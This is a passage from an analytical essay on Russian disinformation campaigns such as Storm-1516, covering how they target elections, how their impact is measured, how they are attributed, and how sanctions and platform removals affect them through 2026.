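| 2024 presidential election | False abuse claims against Tim Walz; staged destruction of Trump ballots | Charges, warnings and statements debunking individual fakes |
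| 2026 midterms | False abuse claims against Talarico and Brown; deepfaked celebrities | No known statement naming Russia |

The Talarico video was close to a repeat of 2024, when Storm-1516 made similar false accusations against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, and also released them in October. Targeting Senate candidates wasn't new for Russia either, given the official warning about congressional races in 2024 and the campaigns of 2022. The dubbed news reports used a method that Russian operators had already tried in Europe. Linvill told NPR that Americans were "just the next in line" after the operators had used the same tactics in half a dozen European countries in the previous six months.

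By the 2026 midterm campaign, search engines and chatbots were answering questions about new rumours in their own words, and some repeated the rumours. The US government had also stopped telling the public which videos were Russian.

### Was Google right?

Almost any Russian activity would fit Google's forecast that operations "may intensify", so testing it requires a more exact comparison. Operations against the United States clearly increased from 2025, but that was not an election year, and nothing published shows an increase from 2024. NewsGuard counted 11 Storm-1516 claims against the United States in 2024, while in 2026 Linvill linked the operation to fakes about two Senate candidates. The true number for 2026 is probably higher, since NPR also mentions invented news reports that accused Democrats of corruption, but it would have to be much higher to support Google's forecast.

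A comparison with 2022 supports the forecast better, because the Talarico video spread much further than anything Graphika described in that year's campaign. But Russia's 2022 operations are also further evidence that it never stopped targeting the West, so its activity in 2026 is harder to call a return.

Storm-1516 attacked American candidates even though new American aid to Ukraine had almost stopped, so current aid cannot fully explain its choice of targets, though the prospect of future aid could. Democrats were well ahead nationally in Reuters polls in October, and a Democratic Congress might have tried to resume help for Kyiv while Trump was easing sanctions on Russia. Linvill thinks that Ukraine "is and has to be" Russia's main issue. If so, even a smear that never mentions the war could be meant to help Russia in Ukraine.

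Looking at Republicans who support Ukraine could help distinguish between the explanations. If Russia mainly cares about the war, its operators should have attacked some of them too, as Warner and Himes said the intelligence suggested. The candidates in the known videos were all Democrats, but with only two or three cases, all in competitive states, that may be chance.

Google's other claim, that operators are using AI more, is better supported. Every Russian fake that researchers described in detail that autumn seems to have involved a generated voice or an altered face. But this was only partly new, since Russian campaigns were already cloning voices in 2025.

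The record is also incomplete. Researchers told NPR that they expected more fakes about voting and ballot counting around election day, but NPR, the Associated Press and Brandt all published their accounts before the polls closed. The intelligence agencies' assessment of the 2022 midterms did not become public until December 2023, and there is little reason to expect this one sooner. So far, the campaign looks like Russia's usual election activity with better tools. 2027 will be a stronger test of that, because the United States has no national election that year and operators will have less reason to target it.

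## Do the campaigns change what people think or do?

The fake accusation against James Talarico got about 857,000 views in a day, but nobody knows how many Texans saw it, believed it or voted differently because of it. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* notes that "impact" might mean online reach, real-world outcomes or shifts in attitudes. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* separates effort, exposure and effect. The table below uses slightly finer steps, because people often treat evidence for one step as evidence for the next.

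| Step | Usual evidence | What people wrongly take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Operators publish something | Number of posts, articles or videos | Many people saw it |
| A platform displays it | View counts | Many people read it |
| Real people read it | Searches, genuine replies, audience surveys | They believed it |
| Readers change their minds | Experiments, repeated surveys | They will act on it |
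| People act | Votes, protests, changes of policy | The operators got what they wanted |

In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told people attending one of them to bring guns. Nimmo (2020) admits in *The Breakout Scale* that he first took this for a success. But fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt. The operators may have wanted a crowd or a fight, and we can't judge whether they succeeded without knowing which.

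### What 274 million views means

Huet and colleagues at NewsGuard counted 274 million views on X for the 34 false claims that Storm-1516 made about France and Germany between January 2025 and February 2026. The subheading of their article described these views as "hundreds of millions of viewers". In *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine*, Vlahčević Lisinski (2026) repeated the number in August without explaining what a view is.

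The number of views on an X post can exceed the number of people who saw it. According to X's *About view counts*, the platform counts a view whenever a logged-in user views a post, whether on their home page, in a search or on a profile. Seeing the same post on a computer and then on a phone counts as two views, and authors' views of their own posts count too. The total also doesn't show whether a person read the post or played the video to the end.

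The posts had far fewer viewers than views, because someone who follows several pro-Russian accounts will see many of these stories, and each story many times. If bots produced 30 per cent of the views and each real person saw 20 of the posts over the fourteen months, the 274 million views would represent about 9.6 million people, some of them outside France and Germany. Both assumptions are invented, and only X could supply the real figures.

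Views are also cheap to buy. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation* describes a test in which €252 bought 206,234 views, 200 likes and 17,442 fake comments. At that price, 274 million views would cost about €335,000. Anthropic found that a Turkish company had used Claude to build a dashboard for about a thousand fake X accounts. The user could set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views for the Malaysian prime minister.

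None of this proves that Storm-1516 bought its views, and the evidence on bots is mixed. According to *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026), VIGINUM's study of 77 Storm-1516 operations found no widespread use of bots and found that paid influencers with large followings did most of the spreading. But VIGINUM's study ended in March 2025. Huet and colleagues list bot accounts among Storm-1516's tools, and *Hungary for more* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) found a network of inauthentic accounts spreading its stories before Hungary's election in April 2026. Bots may account for a larger share of the recent views than of the earlier ones.

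The total is more useful for comparing periods, if the share of fake views stayed about the same. NewsGuard reported that views of the claims about France and Germany rose by about half during 2025, from 97 million in the first six months to 147 million in the last six. The operators also published half again as many claims, 18 compared with 12, so the average stayed at a little over 8 million views per claim. The total is not exceptional for X. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) reports that two pro-Iranian networks had more than a billion views in the first month of the Iran war, while Storm-1516's claims averaged about 20 million a month.

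### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo proposed the six-category Breakout Scale because totals like these are misleading. The best-known example is the estimate that 126 million Americans could have seen the Internet Research Agency's posts on Facebook. It confirmed that the operation was big but left out other platforms and did not show how often anyone had seen the posts. Investigators who find an operation in progress cannot measure changes in opinion either, but they can see whether a story has spread beyond the group where operators planted it, which it must do before it can influence anyone else.

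| Category | How far the material has travelled | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | It reaches new communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading | A pro-China network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
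| Three | It spreads through several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | An Iranian fake about the World Cup in Qatar, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | Donald Trump's 2016 claim, promoted by Sputnik, that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton |
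| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The GRU's theft of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chairwoman resigned |

An operation can move up or down the scale as its audience changes. A high category means only that the operation had a chance to influence people. For example, a politician might repeat a false story in a debate and persuade nobody.

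OpenAI put the International Burke Institute, the sham think tank it exposed in August 2026, at the lower end of Category Three. Most posts had few views and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI saw some signs that the material had reached real audiences. The follower counts are weak evidence of that because operators can buy followers.

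Anthropic gave Category Four to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that used Claude to write scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the capital, Bangui. The station broadcast the material every day, and Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried it. The rating seems generous under Nimmo's definition, which requires an operation's material to break out into the mainstream media. The Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017, according to the research project All Eyes on Wagner, and I wouldn't count propaganda broadcast on a station set up for that purpose as a breakout. The coverage in local news outlets is a better reason for the rating, if those outlets were independent. The radio audience may well have been large, but Anthropic gives no listening figures.

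By the same definitions, Storm-1516's story about Zelensky's yachts reached Category Five, because American senators repeated it.

Most of the influence material that Anthropic found in 2026 drew little or no genuine engagement. One French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and Anthropic put it in Category Two because almost nobody outside the network responded. The exception was state media, which already had audiences on radio, satellite and television, though results varied there too. One item written with Claude became a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, while other text was broadcast.

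Anthropic banned some operators before they could build an audience, which partly explains its finding. Anthropic also cannot see what happens to material after it leaves Claude. But the finding fits the other evidence. According to NewsGuard, Operation Overload's videos also spread far less than Storm-1516's.

The scale works less well for operations that do not need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* gives the example of fake personas that build relationships inside a community, and proposes a framework that also covers private exchanges between people and AI. An operator who spent months befriending twelve parliamentary aides would get a low rating on the scale, even if all twelve changed their advice.

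### Exposure in 2016 and the argument about it

The best-known study of whether Russian posts changed anyone's mind is about the 2016 American election. Gregory Eady and colleagues, who published it in *Nature Communications* in 2023, combined surveys of American Twitter users with data on the accounts those people followed to estimate who had been exposed to the Internet Research Agency's posts. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote against Clinton, saw the most. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. A study of Twitter users in late 2017, led by Christopher Bail, also found no effect on political attitudes or behaviour.

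These results are good evidence against the popular belief that Russian trolls on Twitter decided the election. They do not cover Facebook or the stolen Democratic emails, and they cannot rule out a very small effect.

A more serious objection, from Warren and colleagues, is that such studies measure only direct exposure. Suppose a false story lowers support for Ukraine by two points among people who see the original post, and by the same amount among everyone else, who hear it from a friend or a senator. A study comparing the two groups would find no difference, even though support had fallen in both. Indirect exposure could have hidden an effect in this way in 2016. But the same objection applies to almost any null result, so it needs evidence of its own.

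### Changing the subject

Warren and colleagues looked for that evidence in what people posted and searched for online. They took 11 Storm-1516 stories, released between July 2023 and December 2024, about luxuries that Zelensky or his wife had supposedly bought. These stories are unusually easy to trace because hardly anyone had mentioned Zelensky together with "Bugatti" or "Cartier" before. For each story, they measured the share of posts about the Zelenskys that contained its keywords, from four weeks before its release to four weeks after. They did the same for Google searches. They also had a language model sort a sample of 40,000 posts to see whether talk of corruption in general had increased.

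They then estimated this equation for each measure:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + B₀Week0ᵢₜ + B₁Week1ᵢₜ + B₂Week2ᵢₜ + B₃Week3ᵢₜ + B₄Week4ᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the share for story i in week t, and aᵢ is that story's average share in the four weeks before release. B₀ is the average rise in the week of release, B₁ is the rise one week later, and so on. eᵢₜ is the part of the share not explained by the other terms.

| Measure | Share before release | Rise in the week of release | Rise one week later |
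|---|---|---|---|
| X posts with the story's keywords | Under 0.1% | 7.6 points | 0.9 points |
| X posts alleging corruption | 10.2% | 6.8 points | None detected |
| Google searches with the story's keywords | 0.1% | 5.3 points | 2.5 points |

This is the strongest published evidence that a Russian campaign has affected public discussion. The rise in all talk of corruption shows that the new stories did not merely replace older accusations. The searches suggest that real people were involved. Removing the accounts with the fewest followers, which are the most likely to be bots, left the results on X similar or made them larger. However, the method assumes that nothing else drew attention to Zelensky's supposed corruption in the same weeks, and 11 stories are a small sample.

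The effect was also brief. The stories were released during 11 weeks of a 78-week period, so over the whole period they added only about one corruption post to every hundred posts about the Zelenskys. Warren and colleagues call this an increase of about 10 per cent, which is correct because about ten in every hundred posts were already about corruption. They also suggest that Storm-1516 may have influenced 7 to 10 per cent of the discussion of all its chosen topics throughout the period. That would be true only if its other stories did as well as these. The yacht story was one of its greatest successes, so the average effect was probably smaller.

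A person who searches for "Zelensky yacht" may believe the story, doubt it or find it funny. The study therefore shows only a change in attention, as it acknowledges. It argues that attention can be enough to influence legislators, who tend to take up the subjects their supporters discuss. If a congressman's feed fills with complaints about Ukrainian corruption, he may conclude that voters want to cut aid, even if few have changed their minds. This is plausible, but the study did not test whether any legislator reacted this way.

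Warren and colleagues also mention that support for Ukraine has fallen among Republican-leaning Americans but not among Democrats. This is poor evidence for Storm-1516's influence, since Republicans were also listening to Trump.

In an interview published as *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill said that Storm-1516 is not trying to change what anyone thinks. He is inferring the operators' aim from their behaviour. He also said that the stories' share of the conversation was one that "any marketing company would be proud of". The comparison is fair, but a large share of the conversation doesn't show that the stories changed what people think or do. Other Russian operators do want to change opinions, or at least tell the Kremlin that they have.

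### Experiments with AI text and deepfakes

Experiments avoid the problem of exposure because the researchers decide who reads what. In *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported on nearly 77,000 people in Britain who discussed political issues with 19 AI models. The conversations changed people's views and were more persuasive than a written message. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

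Russian campaigns are known to do little that resembles those conversations. The Burke Institute's operators used ChatGPT to write single replies on Substack, and most other campaigns post articles and videos. Participants in an experiment also pay attention because researchers ask them to, whereas people on X can scroll past. The DC Weekly experiment, in which readers agreed more with the site's claims than people who had not read them, has the same weakness. Such experiments measure how propaganda affects people who read it, so they probably overstate its effect on the average person who comes across it online. But conversation is the obvious next step for operators, and the models of late 2026 are much better at it than the ones Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

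In an experiment that Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, a deepfake video convinced nearly half of the Americans who saw it that a political scandal had happened. A text headline or an audio recording of the same invented scandal was about as convincing. If this holds for newer deepfakes, which look much better, the man in the Talarico video may have made the accusation spread further without making it more believable.

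### Larger effects, or small ones?

People who expect larger effects often point to harm that does not depend on persuasion. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues in *Storm-1516* that the operation aims more to confuse people than to convince them. Such confusion could also damage trust in real newspapers, but this is hard to test because trust can fall for many other reasons.

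The burden on victims is easier to document, and it exists whether or not any reader believes the stories. In February 2026 a fake French news site published forged emails that linked Emmanuel Macron to Jeffrey Epstein. The story appeared in 38,000 posts on X, and the French foreign ministry answered it through an account it had set up to rebut foreign disinformation. The fake article carried the name of Victor Cousin, a reporter at *Le Parisien* who had nothing to do with it. Huet and colleagues found that Storm-1516 had used the names of eight other French journalists since June 2025. An airport manager, a British publisher and the German chancellor's press office all had to spend time denying the story about Friedrich Merz's plane.

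Repeated false stories might also do harm that a single story cannot. *When lies are spread as truths*, a study by the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, examined one false story about the arms maker Kongsberg and judged the direct damage limited. It warned that many similar stories over a long time could erode the trust of customers and the public. The worry is reasonable, because psychologists have often found that people are more likely to believe a statement they have heard before, but FFI had not observed such an effect.

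The campaigns are probably most likely to have a large effect through politicians, because some of those who repeat false claims also vote on aid. Showing that a claim changed a vote would require evidence of the politician's reasons, since one who already opposes the aid may repeat the claim just because it supports that position.

The case for small effects rests on the studies of 2016 and 2017, the low engagement that AI companies report, and the many operations that plainly failed. FFI's *Økende, komplekst og uoversiktlig* describes a pro-Russian hacker group that ran a campaign before Norway's 2025 election and claimed attacks on Norwegian websites, including the Conservative Party's. The institute judged that the campaign had no impact on the result. People also see far more political material from their own parties and newspapers than from Russia. On present evidence, it seems most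 likely that a typical operation changes almost nobody's mind, but that a few stories, spread by well-known people, change what people discuss for a week or two.

### Why contractors' claims are weak evidence

The Social Design Agency's leaked files contain many claims of success. Olga Lautman, writing for the think tank CEPA, reports that the agency produced 33.9 million comments on social media in the first four months of 2024. That would be about 280,000 a day. Even if the number is accurate, it counts the comments produced, whether or not anyone read them.

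In another leaked message, a manager wrote that public opinion in the target countries was gradually turning against support for Ukraine. Lautman acknowledges that this may be self-serving but believes that it "contains some truth". Opinion may have moved as voters grew tired of a long war and its costs. In the message as Lautman quotes it, the manager doesn't show that opinion moved further than it would have without the agency.

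The agency also wrote that people around the world saw the far right's gains in the 2024 European Parliament elections as a success for Russian propaganda. This would let it share the credit without showing that it had won any votes. It had good reason to seek credit because it wanted to expand, and the same leak contains a proposal for a new centre in Kaliningrad to target the Baltic states, Poland and Germany.

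### What the elections in Moldova and Hungary show

Russia's side lost two elections it had worked hard to influence. In Moldova in September 2025, President Maia Sandu's pro-European party kept its majority in parliament, with about 50 per cent of the vote. Russian operators had spread false accusations against Sandu for months. According to Anthropic, for example, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce articles for Russian state media and amplified fabricated claims about Sandu.

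The campaign did not achieve its apparent goal, but the election result cannot establish whether it had any effect, because nobody knows how Moldovans would have voted without it. Sandu's party won 55 seats, down from 63 in 2021. Propaganda may explain some of that loss, but so may high prices or the party's four years in office. Russia has also used money in Moldova, so even a win for the parties it favoured would not have shown that false stories sway voters. Before the 2024 presidential election, customs officers intercepted about €900,000 in undeclared cash, allegedly meant for protests and buying votes.

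In Hungary, Moscow wanted to keep the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, in power. *Putin's GRU-linked Election Fixers Are Already in Budapest to Help Orbán* (Panyi, 2026) reported, citing European security sources, that a team overseen by Sergei Kiriyenko had gone to Hungary to help him. Storm-1516 attacked the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, partly through 36 TikTok accounts that had switched from marketing to politics in January, according to Defense One (2026). In April Magyar's party won a majority large enough to change the constitution.

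Russia's part in this is difficult to separate from Orbán's. Research described in Baltic News' *Study* found that TikTok posts with Kremlin-aligned messages increased sixteenfold between December and March, but Orbán's party and friendly media did most of the spreading. The public discussion did not shift. EDMO also judged that the Russian material had limited reach compared with the government's own disinformation.

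*Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (Teczár, 2026) gives several explanations for Orbán's defeat, drawn from interviews with Ágnes Urbán, who runs a media watchdog, and Péter Krekó, a social psychologist who heads a research institute. Urbán said forecasts based on the economy had predicted the result fairly well. If so, propaganda may have mattered less in earlier elections too. Krekó thought voters had stopped believing the government after a scandal over a presidential pardon. Both thought early warnings about Russian interference had helped, and Krekó said the interference had turned against Orbán's party. In a survey in late March, most voters named Russia as the main external threat to the election. Meta and Google had also stopped carrying political advertisements, which made Orbán's money less useful.

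One election is not enough to determine which of these explanations is right. Urbán and Krekó also study propaganda for a living, so they may be inclined to credit the warnings. The size of the defeat shows that Russian help and a powerful domestic media machine could not save an unpopular government. It is weaker evidence about close races, where a one-point shift, which would be hidden in a landslide, could decide the outcome.

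Krekó also gave an example of propaganda that did change beliefs. Before the 2022 election, more than half of Hungarian voters believed the opposition would send men to fight in Ukraine. But that claim came from their own government, which controlled much of the country's media and could repeat it every day.

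## How are the campaigns traced and disrupted, and do they come back?

Before anyone can sanction an operator or remove a network, investigators have to show which websites and accounts belong together and, if they can, who pays for them. *Attribution Russian information influence*, a joint report on how to do this, divides the evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual kinds, which correspond roughly to servers and domain records, the habits of operators, and the stories they tell.

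### Servers, habits and slips of language

Technical evidence helped investigators trace a fake campaign website from 2024. Just before France's parliamentary election, the site offered voters a "Macron bonus" of €100 for supporting Ensemble, the president's coalition. It copied the coalition's design, and its address, ensemble-24.fr, left out only two digits of the real one. The operators registered the address on 19 June, a week before the story appeared. The site shared two server addresses with a fake Berlin weekly, and another site in John Mark Dougan's CopyCop network had neighbouring ones. VIGINUM concluded with high confidence that CopyCop's operators had registered the site, according to SGDSN's May 2025 study of the campaign, *Rapport Storm 1516*.

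A shared server is weak evidence by itself, because hosting companies often put unrelated customers on the same machine. VIGINUM also compared how the operators had registered, configured and used their sites. It linked at least 293 past and present sites to CopyCop, and found that Dougan had registered at least 84 addresses on 10 May 2024.

The operators have since made this work harder. They increasingly use Cloudflare, which hides a website's real server, and they give almost every site a different design. The SGDSN report adds that they stopped making mistakes that investigators had described in public. Publishing the evidence for an attribution can therefore help the operators avoid detection.

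Behavioural evidence matters more for Operation Overload, which mainly posts videos and pictures. ISD identified the campaign's accounts by their creation dates, AI voiceovers, stolen logos, and the QR codes and puzzle pieces in their pictures. It also looked for contact with suspected bot networks. One network on X makes all its reposts of an item within the same minute, and another reposts once a minute for hours. Real readers are unlikely to do either. But if the campaign dropped its usual logos and puzzle pieces, ISD might miss some of its posts and wrongly conclude that it was shrinking.

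Slips of language are weaker evidence of who is responsible. The phrase "the Svetofor coalition" on the International Burke Institute's website suggests that the author spoke a Slavic language, but Russian speakers live in many countries, including Israel, where the institute claimed to be based. OpenAI found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not determine how they were connected to the ChatGPT users in Russia.

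### How strong is the case against the GRU?

Evidence about who pays usually comes from leaks and intelligence services. In October 2024 the *Washington Post* reported on more than 150 documents it had obtained from a European intelligence service. Gnidaproject, a research newsletter that follows Storm-1516, writes in *John Dougan's "Cuban" connection to Valery Korovin and CGE* that the documents show payments to Dougan from Yury Khoroshenky, a contact at the GRU. Until the *Post*'s report, gnidaproject had doubted that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE) was involved.

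Governments have since made statements of varying strength. The table below draws on the US Treasury's announcement, the French report, Connor's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over 'hybrid' attacks* (2025), the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025), and the press article *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*.

| Date | Who | Position on the GRU and Storm-1516 |
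|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | US Treasury | The GRU directed and funded the Center |
| May 2025 | VIGINUM | Could not confirm that Khoroshenky or his unit was directly involved |
| December 2025 | German government | Russia used Storm-1516 to try to influence the German election |
| December 2025 | Council of the EU | Reports link Dougan to the GRU, "suggesting" Russian support and direction |
| 2026 | VIGINUM, according to the press | The GRU runs the campaign |

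News reports of the German statement differ on how sure Berlin was, though all three covered the same spokesman on the same day. Connor writes that Germany was "now certain" that Russia had tried to influence the vote. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference* (2025) says investigators "believe" the GRU tried to do so. Insurance Journal's *Germany Summons Russian Envoy Over Surge in Cyberattacks* (2025) reports "clear evidence" of GRU involvement in two incidents. The Russian embassy called the accusations "baseless, unfounded and absurd".

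The Council's decision is not separate evidence, because it relied on reports from Western authorities and investigators. VIGINUM did its own checks in 2025. In leaked Russian data, it found a Yury Khoroshenky whose listed address was the GRU's headquarters, a mistake that had previously exposed other officers. It also found that the programme of a 2022 Moscow conference described a man with the same first name and patronymic, and a similar surname, as the Center's deputy director. Dougan took part in the conference too. VIGINUM still called Khoroshenky only a "potential officer" of Unit 29155, the GRU's sabotage unit.

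The files that leaked from the Social Design Agency (SDA) in 2026 suggest that Russia's Presidential Administration also directs Storm-1516. In leaked chats, Sofia Zakharova, an official in the Administration, discussed reports on two Storm-1516 stories with someone who used the name "Edward Bernays". Gnidaproject, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, is certain that the Storm-1516 team wrote those reports. It thinks several of the Kremlin's contractors probably used the chat server, which would explain why the SDA's files contain accounts of stories the agency may not have produced.

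Gnidaproject considers it highly likely that "Bernays" is connected to the GRU, mainly because the two also discussed sabotage in France and Germany that resembles known GRU operations. This is suggestive, but a contractor who arranged such stunts could have had the same conversations. Gnidaproject also says the GRU's exact role is "not entirely clear". It has found no clear evidence that Dougan worked on the campaign's websites after 2024, although his voice appears in at least one later video. The payments from Khoroshenky are therefore good evidence that the GRU supported Dougan's network, but weaker evidence that the GRU commands everything Storm-1516 does now.

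### Coordination and coincidence

Investigators can also wrongly assume that actors who tell the same story are working together, which Sadowski and Wahlstrom warn against.

The order of events can help distinguish coordination from coincidence. On 20 October 2023 somebody registered azov-france.fr, a website that VIGINUM attributes with high confidence to Project Lakhta, the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisation. Ten days later Storm-1516 publicised the new site by releasing a video of an Algerian who claimed to have joined Ukraine's Azov battalion. Lakhta's accounts then helped spread the video. VIGINUM reasonably concluded that the two teams must have been in contact.

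The Pravda network, by contrast, repeated at least 15 of Storm-1516's stories, but VIGINUM judged that this was probably opportunistic. The network republishes pro-Russian material in bulk, so a repeated story is weak evidence of coordination. An analyst who treated the two as one operation would exaggerate its size and might blame the GRU for automated copying.

People can see an operation where there isn't one. In May 2026 the Baltic states had drone alerts, Latvia had power cuts, and officials in Vilnius had to go to shelters. Russia was also claiming that Ukraine planned to attack from Latvia. Supe-Tetarenko (2026), of the investigative outlet Re:Baltica, calls these events "a convergence of unrelated developments". Blaming Moscow for all of them would have made Russia look more powerful than it was.

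### Sanctions and seizures

The EU has sanctioned the SDA twice, first in 2023 over the war in Ukraine and again in November 2026, when it added the agency and 24 employees to a separate list for operations against the EU. The measures include asset freezes and travel bans, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group* (2026). Martin's *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (2026) reports that Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the 24 employees. The EU sanctioned a total of 30 people and two entities that day, including the hacktivist group NoName057(16), according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026).

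Sanctions have not stopped the work. Leaked files show the SDA making plans in 2026, three years after the first EU sanctions. Agence Europe's *Hybrid threats* reports that the EU sanctioned Unit 29155 in December 2024, but VIGINUM then counted more Storm-1516 operations a month than before. The EU sanctioned Dougan in December 2025, but a travel ban has little effect on him because he lives in Moscow and has no plans to leave. Russia awarded him a medal that same month, according to The Ukrainian Week.

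The measures may matter more to people with money or business in the EU. Reuters' *EU imposes sanctions on two Russian entities* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the EU sanctioned the media platform Euromore and Pravfond, a Russian foundation that officially supports Russians living abroad. Pravfond had funded a Sputnik journalist's Telegram channels in the Baltic states. Politis' *EU Imposes New Sanctions Over Russian Hybrid Threats and Disinformation* notes that EU citizens and companies are not allowed to give money to anyone on the sanctions list. Martin writes that the newer sanctions regime also lets the EU ban transactions involving servers and network equipment. Such a ban could hurt the SDA more than a travel ban, if European hosting companies enforced it.

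In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 domains that Doppelganger was using and published an affidavit describing how its operators worked. The campaign has slowed since then. The seizure may have contributed, as may the leak of the SDA's files at about the same time or a client who preferred other projects.

The leak caused trouble inside the SDA, though the agency kept its client. In the newer chats, Zakharova drew up questions for Ilya Gambashidze and Nikolai Tupikin, who run the agency's operations. She wanted to know why Gambashidze had taken notes at closed meetings, how a foreign intelligence service had broken into the network so easily, and whether either man worked for a foreign government.

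### Bans on state media and removals by platforms

The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik has the largest measured effect of any countermeasure. Sputnik's French-language site lost most of its visitors, though some may have moved to mirror sites or Telegram instead.

Social media platforms have become better at removing Operation Overload's posts. ISD found that X removed 73 per cent of the posts in its sample from the second quarter of 2025, up from 20 per cent in the first. TikTok and Bluesky removed more than 90 per cent. ISD believes the removals limited the campaign's reach, and they probably did. But the posts that stayed online reached no notable real audience either, so the campaign might have failed without the removals.

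Storm-1516 is harder to stop this way because it relies on people with established followings and its stories spread quickly. To support the fake story about Emmanuel Macron and Jeffrey Epstein, the operators had prepared 91 other fake articles under the same stolen byline. The site closed the same day, but by then the story had more than a million views, according to *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*.

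The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, including risks to elections, and lets the European Commission fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024, partly over deceptive advertising and disinformation, and one against TikTok that December over Romania's presidential election.

In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the act, ordering X to pay €120 million over its paid "verified" badges, its poor archive of advertisements and the obstacles it created for researchers seeking data. Better access would help investigators, but the fine did not punish X for carrying any Russian campaign.

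Bans by AI companies stop only part of an operation. OpenAI closed the accounts that promoted the Burke Institute, but its models had not written the articles on the institute's website, so the site could continue without them. Banned users can also switch to open-weight models. The investigation was more useful than the ban because it led OpenAI from a few social media posts to a previously unreported sham think tank.

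### Do the campaigns come back?

Sadowski and Wahlstrom write that the connections between pro-Russia actors make the whole ecosystem "resilient to limited scope disruptions". They do not say how large a disruption can be and still count as limited, so almost any recovery fits the claim, but the recoveries are well documented.

In early 2024 Western hosting companies blocked several of Dougan's older sites. According to the *Washington Post*'s documents, he may then have asked the Center and the GRU to help him set up a new server. He soon registered dozens of new addresses, including the 84 in one day. According to gnidaproject, Storm-1516's operators set up about 100 fake news sites for Germany's election in February 2025 and at least 175 for Moldova's that September. Outside such large campaigns, they now tend to make a throwaway site for each story, so blocking the site after the story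 has spread has almost no effect.

DFRLab found the campaign active against the Baltic states in September 2026, and a month later it was spreading fakes about American Senate candidates.

The Russian state caused the most severe disruption when it closed Prigozhin's media group after his mutiny in June 2023. VIGINUM believes that some of the group's resources then went to Storm-1516. At least 17 of the foreign outlets that published Storm-1516's stories had earlier published material for Lakhta. VIGINUM dates Storm-1516's first operation to 20 August 2023, three days before Prigozhin died in a plane crash, so his death cannot have led to the campaign's creation.

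So GTIG is right that the campaigns survive, but disruption can still be useful, because an operation can survive and lose most of its audience, as Sputnik's French site did. Operation Overload also kept producing videos after the platforms stepped up removals, but most of them still seem to reach few people.

### American and European defences since 2025

The Trump administration has dismantled much of the American system for tracking these operations. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, saying this would free resources and prevent abuses of prosecutors' powers. The same month, CISA put on leave staff who had worked on election security and misinformation. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation, the successor to its Global Engagement Center. In August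 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced plans to break up the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' public warnings in 2024.

These cuts help explain why voters heard so little from the agencies before the 2026 midterms, though the agencies could still have spoken if their leaders had wanted. The armed forces have remained more open. *Russian Hybrid Warfare Activities in Europe*, a Congressional Research Service report, quotes General Alexus Grynkewich, the commander of US forces in Europe, who told Congress in March 2026 that his command saw "a fairly robust amount" of Russian hybrid activity, and mentioned information operations and sabotage.

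Social media companies also share less data with outsiders than they used to. Twitter published archives of posts from state-backed campaigns until around the time Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Now called X, it began charging for most access to its data in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists used to follow how posts spread on Facebook. Meta offers researchers a replacement, but most news organisations cannot use it. AI companies have partly filled the gap with detailed reports, though each company's reports start from people who used its own models.

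European governments, by contrast, have added new measures. The EU created its sanctions regime for destabilising activities in October 2024. According to Politis, the regime covered 69 people and 19 entities after the April 2026 decision. In November 2025 the Commission announced a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, meant to help member states share what they know.

Europe will still be worse off without the American investigators. In 2024, US prosecutors publicly identified Sergei Kiriyenko as the official behind Doppelganger, two years before the EU stated that the SDA's major operations needed his approval. Much of the best new evidence since then has come from hackers and leaks, and nobody can count on getting more that way.

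### The free-speech objections

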